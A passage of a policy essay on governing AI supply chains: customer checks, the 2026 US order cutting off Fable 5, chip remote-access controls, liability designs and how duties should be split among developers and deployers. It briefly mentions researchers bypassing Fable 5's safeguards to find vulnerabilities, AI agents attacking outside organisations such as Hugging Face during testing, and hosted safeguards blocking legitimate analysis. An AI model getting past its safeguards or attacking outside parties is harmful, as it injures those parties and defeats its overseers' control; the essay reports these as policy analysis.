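There are also good reasons to limit the checks. A customer's name reveals little about what the customer will do, and determined users can get round the checks, as the laboratories that copied Claude's abilities through fraudulent accounts show. Honest users lose some privacy, small hosts have to pay for the checks, and anyone who objects can move to a host in a country that does not require them. Monitoring what customers do is more effective but more intrusive. Anthropic keeps the data of customers who use its Fable 5 model for 30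 days so that it can investigate misuse, and acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy has "real costs" for its relations with them. Lawmakers could reasonably exempt students and small businesses by requiring checks only for customers that rent a lot of computing power.

Repositories need a different duty, because most of their visitors only download files. A repository is not the provider of the models it stores, but before offering a systemic-risk model to Europeans, it could check that the developer has named a representative. A regulator could also order a repository with a European office to remove a file. Both measures would be most useful in the first hours after publication, before other sites had copied the file.

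### The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used its power over an American company to cut off access to a model worldwide. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was available only to a small number of trusted partners for computer defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

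On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to deny every foreign national access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A hospital in Dublin that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it that night, and no European regulator had any say in the decision.

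The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. David Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, search for security risks and deal with them, and contribute to standards for later models.

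The order's legality is doubtful. Export law covers the "release" of technology to foreigners, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights or code. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. This does happen, but it hardly justifies cutting off a hospital. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

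The order may also have made foreign customers warier of American hosts. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model customers anywhere could download and run themselves. They call this a response to the order, but Z.ai cannot have trained a model overnight, so the order can have affected only the timing and the advertising. Still, the order gave customers outside the United States a strong reason to want a model that the US government could not switch off.

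### Chips in overseas data centres

The US government's November rule controls hardware instead. US law already required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 official opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that export rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud.

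Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre supplying significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

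"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or several that are linked and share work, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading the chips over connected sites.

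The duty also continues after the chips are sold. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 5,000 H100s to serve local banks and later wants to rent them to a Chinese AI laboratory. It would need an American licence for the new use, even though the company and the chips are both outside the United States. Data centres that were supplying such customers before the rule have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat gives the US government leverage over foreign companies that want to keep buying American chips.

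A laboratory might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, hide its ownership behind another company, or use Chinese chips. The rule also does not require anyone to test a model or make it safer. The data centre has to know who its customer is, but a Chinese developer needs the same licensed chips whether its safety practices are excellent or careless.

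### A hosted model and a local copy

Suppose a clinic in Lyon uses a model from a developer in Shenzhen. The clinic could subscribe to the version the developer hosts in China, or download the weights and run them on its own server.

| Device | Hosted in China | Run on the clinic's server |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that follow the market | Continue while the developer serves EU customers | Apply to the developer, but cannot change the clinic's copy |
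| EU representative | Can pass on an order that the developer is able to carry out | Not required if the model qualifies as open source and has no systemic risk |
| Importer | None if the clinic subscribes directly | None if the clinic downloads the model itself |
| Market exclusion | The developer can block European accounts | The developer can only forbid European use in its licence |
| Duties on hosts and repositories | Work if the host has staff or assets in the EU | There is no host; a repository can only prevent later downloads |
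| Order from the developer's government | Can end access within hours | No effect on the copy |
| Chip controls | Can limit the host's computing power | Can delay the developer's next model |

For the hosted model, the EU's influence depends on the developer wanting European customers. The Chinese government could act faster, since it has direct authority over the company, but it might not share French concerns about the clinic's patients. If a French cloud company hosted the model instead, a French regulator could order that company to switch the model off.

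None of these measures gives a government control over the copy on the clinic's server. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are probably the best chokepoint, but restricting them affects the training of future models and the large-scale use of existing ones, and a clinic needs only one server.

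Running a foreign model locally also has safety benefits. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the attack by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards of leading hosted models got in the way of its analysis. Hugging Face analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events on its own computers, so none of its sensitive data had to leave the company.

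The clinic is the easiest party to reach about the local copy because it has a French address and can turn off its own server. If it adapted the model to suggest drug doses, it could also become the provider of a high-risk system and have to assess that system, with no guarantee of help from the developer in Shenzhen. If it found a fault in the original model, it might have to repair its copy alone or stop using it.

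## Should one party carry the duty, or several?

The clinic in Lyon could switch off its copy of a Chinese model, but only the developer in Shenzhen could correct the model for everyone. In such cases, lawmakers can make one party responsible for the whole supply chain or give each party a duty over its own part.

Lawmakers can concentrate the duty in one party, which is then responsible whatever the others did wrong. Seveso law mostly works this way. This assumes that the party can take the precautions itself or make others take them, and that it can pay. Lawmakers can instead share the duty by making each party responsible for what it controls, as transport and construction law do. This assumes that they can divide the work without leaving a dangerous gap, and that the firms will tell each other what they need to know.

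The purest examples of both designs come from compensation law. Compensation is separate from a preventive duty, but a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

### Nuclear power: one operator pays

Almost every legal system makes the operator of a nuclear plant the only party liable for an accident, according to *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator*. Lawyers call this channelling. In much of Europe the rule comes from the Paris Convention of 1960. The operator must pay even if it was not at fault. Victims have to prove only that the accident caused their losses, but they cannot sue anyone else, such as the maker of a faulty valve (Vasquez Maignan, *Nuclear Liability*, 2024).

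The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official explanation of the treaty, gives several reasons for making the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable for an accident. Victims would otherwise have great difficulty working out which of several firms was legally liable. Operators are in the best position to keep their plants safe. The operator must also carry insurance or other financial security, so that money is available for victims.

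Another stated objective was to exempt builders and suppliers from liability. A company might earn a few thousand dollars from selling a pump and face claims for billions decades later. American reactor makers hoping to export to Europe in the 1950s pressed for this protection, and some would probably not have sold reactors there without it.

The exemption weakens a supplier's reasons to be careful. Under Article 6 of the convention, an operator that has paid the victims can recover money only from an individual who intended the damage, or from someone who expressly agreed in a contract to reimburse it. A careless supplier may therefore pay nothing if its contract contains no such agreement.

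Nuclear suppliers still have to satisfy their customers and the regulator. A utility that spends billions on a reactor employs engineers who can inspect the parts, but a dental practice with an AI receptionist has no such staff. Channelling all liability to deployers would therefore remove a reason for developers to take care and leave little to replace it.

By contrast, *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that AI companies should stay responsible for harm from their systems even when somebody else misuses them, just as nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate. This rule would suit a hosted model, which the host can guard much as an operator guards a plant, but not the downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

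Teichmann (2026) warns in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that if developers carried the whole duty, deployers might use AI recklessly because the provider had certified it.

The case for placing the duty on one party also depends on how much that party can pay. Kierans and colleagues note that the United States caps nuclear liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, although an accident could cost far more. Having a clearly identified operator does not guarantee safety either. They cite research finding that Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

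### Product liability: the victim chooses whom to sue

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) also spares victims from finding the one right firm, but by making several firms liable. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces rules that the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* traces to 1985. It expressly covers software, including AI, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not negligent.

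Suppose a two-person company in Porto sells an assistant that tells farmers how much pesticide to mix. The company pays to license the underlying model from a developer in Stockholm. The model sometimes misreads a decimal comma, so that 0,5 litres becomes 5. A farmworker follows the assistant's advice, is poisoned and suffers losses of €600,000.

If a court finds that both the assistant and the model were defective, the two companies are jointly and severally liable, so the worker can claim the full €600,000 from either. If the Porto company has only €40,000, the worker can claim from the developer, which can then try to recover a share from the Porto company. The developer therefore bears the risk that the Porto company cannot pay. If liability were channelled to the Porto company, the worker would bear that risk unless the company had enough insurance.

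The directive does not let a company use a contract to limit its liability to the victim, but companies can agree among themselves who finally pays. For example, a manufacturer can agree to waive its right to recover money from a small company that supplies its software.

The directive has some important gaps. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the developer had published the model's weights for free, it might argue that this exclusion applied, and if it succeeded, the worker would have a claim against Porto alone. The directive also provides compensation only to people, and only for certain losses, such as injury and damage to private property. It would not help a job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring tool. It would not have helped Hugging Face either, because Hugging Face is a company and the models that attacked it had never been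 on the market.

Joint liability gives the Stockholm developer a reason to care who builds on its model. But it does not require anyone to test how the system handles decimal commas before the accident, and each company might expect the other to do it.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Teichmann explains that, under its main mechanism, a court would have presumed that a provider's breach of an AI Act requirement caused the harm if the requirement existed to prevent that kind of harm. The provider could then have tried to prove otherwise.

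For example, an applicant might have shown that the integrator in Rotterdam had skipped a required bias check on its hiring tool. The applicant would then not have had to prove that the missing check led to the rejection, which is very hard to do from outside the company.

The directive would have carried over the AI Act's gaps, though. Developers of models below the systemic-risk threshold have no general duty to test for bias, so an applicant could not have relied on their failure to test.

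In 2026, attacks by AI agents on outside organisations during testing revived the debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament see a gap in protection when large companies' experiments cause harm. On 22 October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules during a debate in Strasbourg. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants the rules to cover testing and development too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

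The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Commissioner Jozef Síkela also defended the withdrawal, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

Kokalari's answer is weak on compensation. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, points out in Soares's report that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. But a new liability law would not settle who must take precautions unless it also filled the gaps in the Act's duties.

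### How to divide the duties

Teichmann proposes dividing duties between the firms in an AI supply chain according to the principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Control and foreseeability largely match the earlier questions about whether a party controls the hazard and knows enough about it. Capability covers expertise and technical access as well as money. Benefit adds the idea that those who profit from AI should bear a corresponding share of the burden.

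In Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, the goal is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. A party that can prevent a harm much more cheaply than the others should normally do so, but if precautions by two parties work best together, both should take them.

American courts sometimes reason in a similar way. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

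Finding the cheapest precaution for AI requires knowing who uses a model. Suppose the Stockholm developer could correct the decimal fault for €1 million, or each affected firm could block it for €20,000. If 200 firms build products that handle measurements, their separate fixes would cost €4 million, so the developer should correct the model. If only ten firms do, they could block the fault for €200,000 in total. A developer that publishes its weights may not know whether the number of firms is closer to ten or 200.

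Another approach assigns duties according to each firm's role. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* argues that developers, integrators and deployers should each have duties that match what they know and can do. BSA represents software companies, which would benefit from a rule that limits their responsibility for what their customers do. Its argument is still sound as a case against giving a company duties it has no means of carrying out.

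BSA compares its approach to privacy law, which distinguishes a company that decides why and how to use personal data from one that processes the data on that company's instructions. The comparison does not fit AI very well, because a small deployer does not tell the developer how to train a model and usually has to accept the one on offer.

Writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Brown also divides duties by role, but he wants regulators to require firms to pass critical information along the supply chain. He adds that firms need a way to seek redress from one another.

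### When the principles disagree

If the Stockholm developer had published its model's weights for free, the principles would lead to different answers about the decimal fault.

| Principle | Who should act? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Porto company | It runs the copy that farmers use |
| Foreseeability | Both | The developer could expect misread numbers; Porto could expect a dangerous dose |
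| Benefit | Mainly Porto company | It charges farmers, while the developer gives the model away |
| Capability | Developer | It has the staff and computers to retrain the model |
| Lowest cost | Depends | One correction may be cheaper than many separate checks |
| Role | Both | Each deals with its own part |

Teichmann suggests resolving such cases by asking who both controls the problem and can fix it. Before release, that is the developer. Afterwards, the developer can correct its own version but not Porto's copy, and Porto controls its copy but may be unable to retrain it.

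Porto, however, could prevent this accident without retraining the model by adding a few lines of ordinary software that reject any dose above the maximum on the pesticide's label. Who holds the duty should therefore depend on the precaution. The developer should test how the model reads numbers before releasing it, and Porto should check the doses. Benefit is a fair reason to make someone contribute to the cost, but it is less useful for assigning the duty because it does not show who can prevent the poisoning.

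Teichmann attributes the AI Act's lighter rules for open models to the developer's loss of control. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Act does not extend those rules to open models with systemic risk, whose developers lose just as much control. For those models, lawmakers gave more weight to what the developer could foresee and test before release.

### How one firm's duty affects another firm

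These principles treat each firm's behaviour as fairly fixed, but a firm may do less once the law requires another firm to do more. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled this problem mathematically in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*.

The model has two players: a developer that makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, such as a medical software company, that adapts it for a particular market. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The developer then decides how much to invest, or stays out. The specialist sees the result and decides how much to add, or stays out. Finally, they share the revenue, but both earn nothing if either stays out.

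The first version of the paper, which Laufer and colleagues released in March 2025, includes a simple form of the game in which safety is the only thing that matters to customers. Let *d* be the level of safety the developer reaches and *s* the final level. If the companies split the revenue equally and every cost and revenue coefficient is 1, their profits are:

Developer's profit = ½*s* − *d*²

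Specialist's profit = ½*s* − (*s* − *d*)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety, which rise faster as a company does more. Without regulation, the specialist gains from adding safety until it has added 0.25. The developer expects this and also contributes 0.25, so the final level is 0.5. Applying the same formulas to different rules gives these results:

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
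|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.80 for the specialist | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.372 | 0 |
| 0.40 for the developer | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 for the specialist makes the product slightly less safe than no rule. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway, so it stops investing, which loses it a little revenue but saves its entire safety cost. With these figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and safety falls by about a quarter in the worst case.

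A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety to 0.80 in the table but leaves the specialist with no profit. Suitable minimums for both companies work better. Each company would earn more if both did more for safety, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so unless the law requires it.

Both versions of the paper analyse the full game, in which the companies choose how much to invest in performance as well as safety. In the June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues tested 105,651 combinations of rules for one set of costs and again found that some reduced safety and others benefited both companies. They also proved that a weak rule for the specialist can backfire in a wide class of these games. Letting the companies negotiate how to share the revenue did not reliably prevent this. A rule for the developer alone never backfired, but badly set rules for both companies could.

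In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to food safety. If only restaurants had to inspect ingredients, their suppliers might relax their own checks. The EU AI Act creates a similar risk that developers below the systemic-risk threshold will do less safety work, because the integrators that use their models in high-risk systems have much stricter safety duties.

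### What the model leaves out

Laufer writes in the same article that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. It shows that a weak rule can backfire but does not estimate how often. Several of its assumptions also limit how far it applies to AI.

It treats safety as a single quantity that the specialist can always increase. This is reasonable when the specialist can add a dose check to make up for an unreliable model. It is much less reasonable when the model can help make a biological weapon, because a medical software company cannot remove that ability from other people's copies. Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe, a possibility the formulas exclude.

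The backfiring result holds only if the market already rewards some safety. If the developer and specialist would invest nothing in safety without regulation, a rule cannot reduce their investment. Farmers will probably pay more for an assistant that gives correct doses, but few customers will pay to reduce a small risk of catastrophe for everyone else. The result is therefore more relevant to ordinary product faults than to the most extreme risks.

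The proofs also cover only one specialist, and the model leaves out competition between companies. A developer with rivals might keep investing in safety to win customers, or might cut that investment to lower its prices. The model assumes regulators can measure safety and enforce the minimum, which is hard for general-purpose AI. Its results are a good reason to check how a proposed duty would change other firms' incentives, but they are weak evidence for setting any particular level of safety.

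### When everybody's duty becomes nobody's

Sharing duties can fail even if every firm has suitable incentives. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. At Grenfell Tower, for example, several firms each assumed that another was checking the cladding.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by naming one party as the lead. The lead must find out who is taking each precaution and deal with any that nobody has taken, but it does not have to take them all itself. The Porto company would be a natural lead for its farming assistant, because it knows what the finished product does. Before launch, it would have to ask the developer whether anyone had tested the model on decimal commas. If the developer refused to answer, the company would have to run the test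 or choose another model. Requiring the developer to answer would make the company's job much more feasible.

The law also needs a default duty holder in case there is no lead. Construction law gives unfilled coordinating roles to the client, and the Product Liability Directive has a similar fallback for compensation. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. If there is neither, the victim can claim from the company that stores and dispatches the product. A seller can become liable if it cannot identify one of these companies or its own supplier within a month, so sellers have a reason to keep good records.

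For AI, the default duty could fall on whoever puts the system into use. Someone would then always legally hold the duty, but a farming cooperative might have to test software it does not understand. Lawmakers could require such a deployer to hire a competent lead before using a high-risk system, so that the duty does not simply fall on the party least able to perform it.

The law can also prevent parties from contracting out of their duties. Otherwise, a developer with strong bargaining power could make its customers take on all the duties. The Product Liability Directive applies this rule to liability towards victims, and Australian safety law applies it to preventive duties.

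A contract can still shift the cost of compensation to another party. The Stockholm developer could keep its legal duty to test the model but require its Porto customer to repay any compensation the developer had to pay farmworkers. The Porto customer might not have the money, but a larger customer would, and the developer would then have less reason to test carefully. Lawmakers could make such a term unenforceable when the developer has failed to meet its own safety duty.
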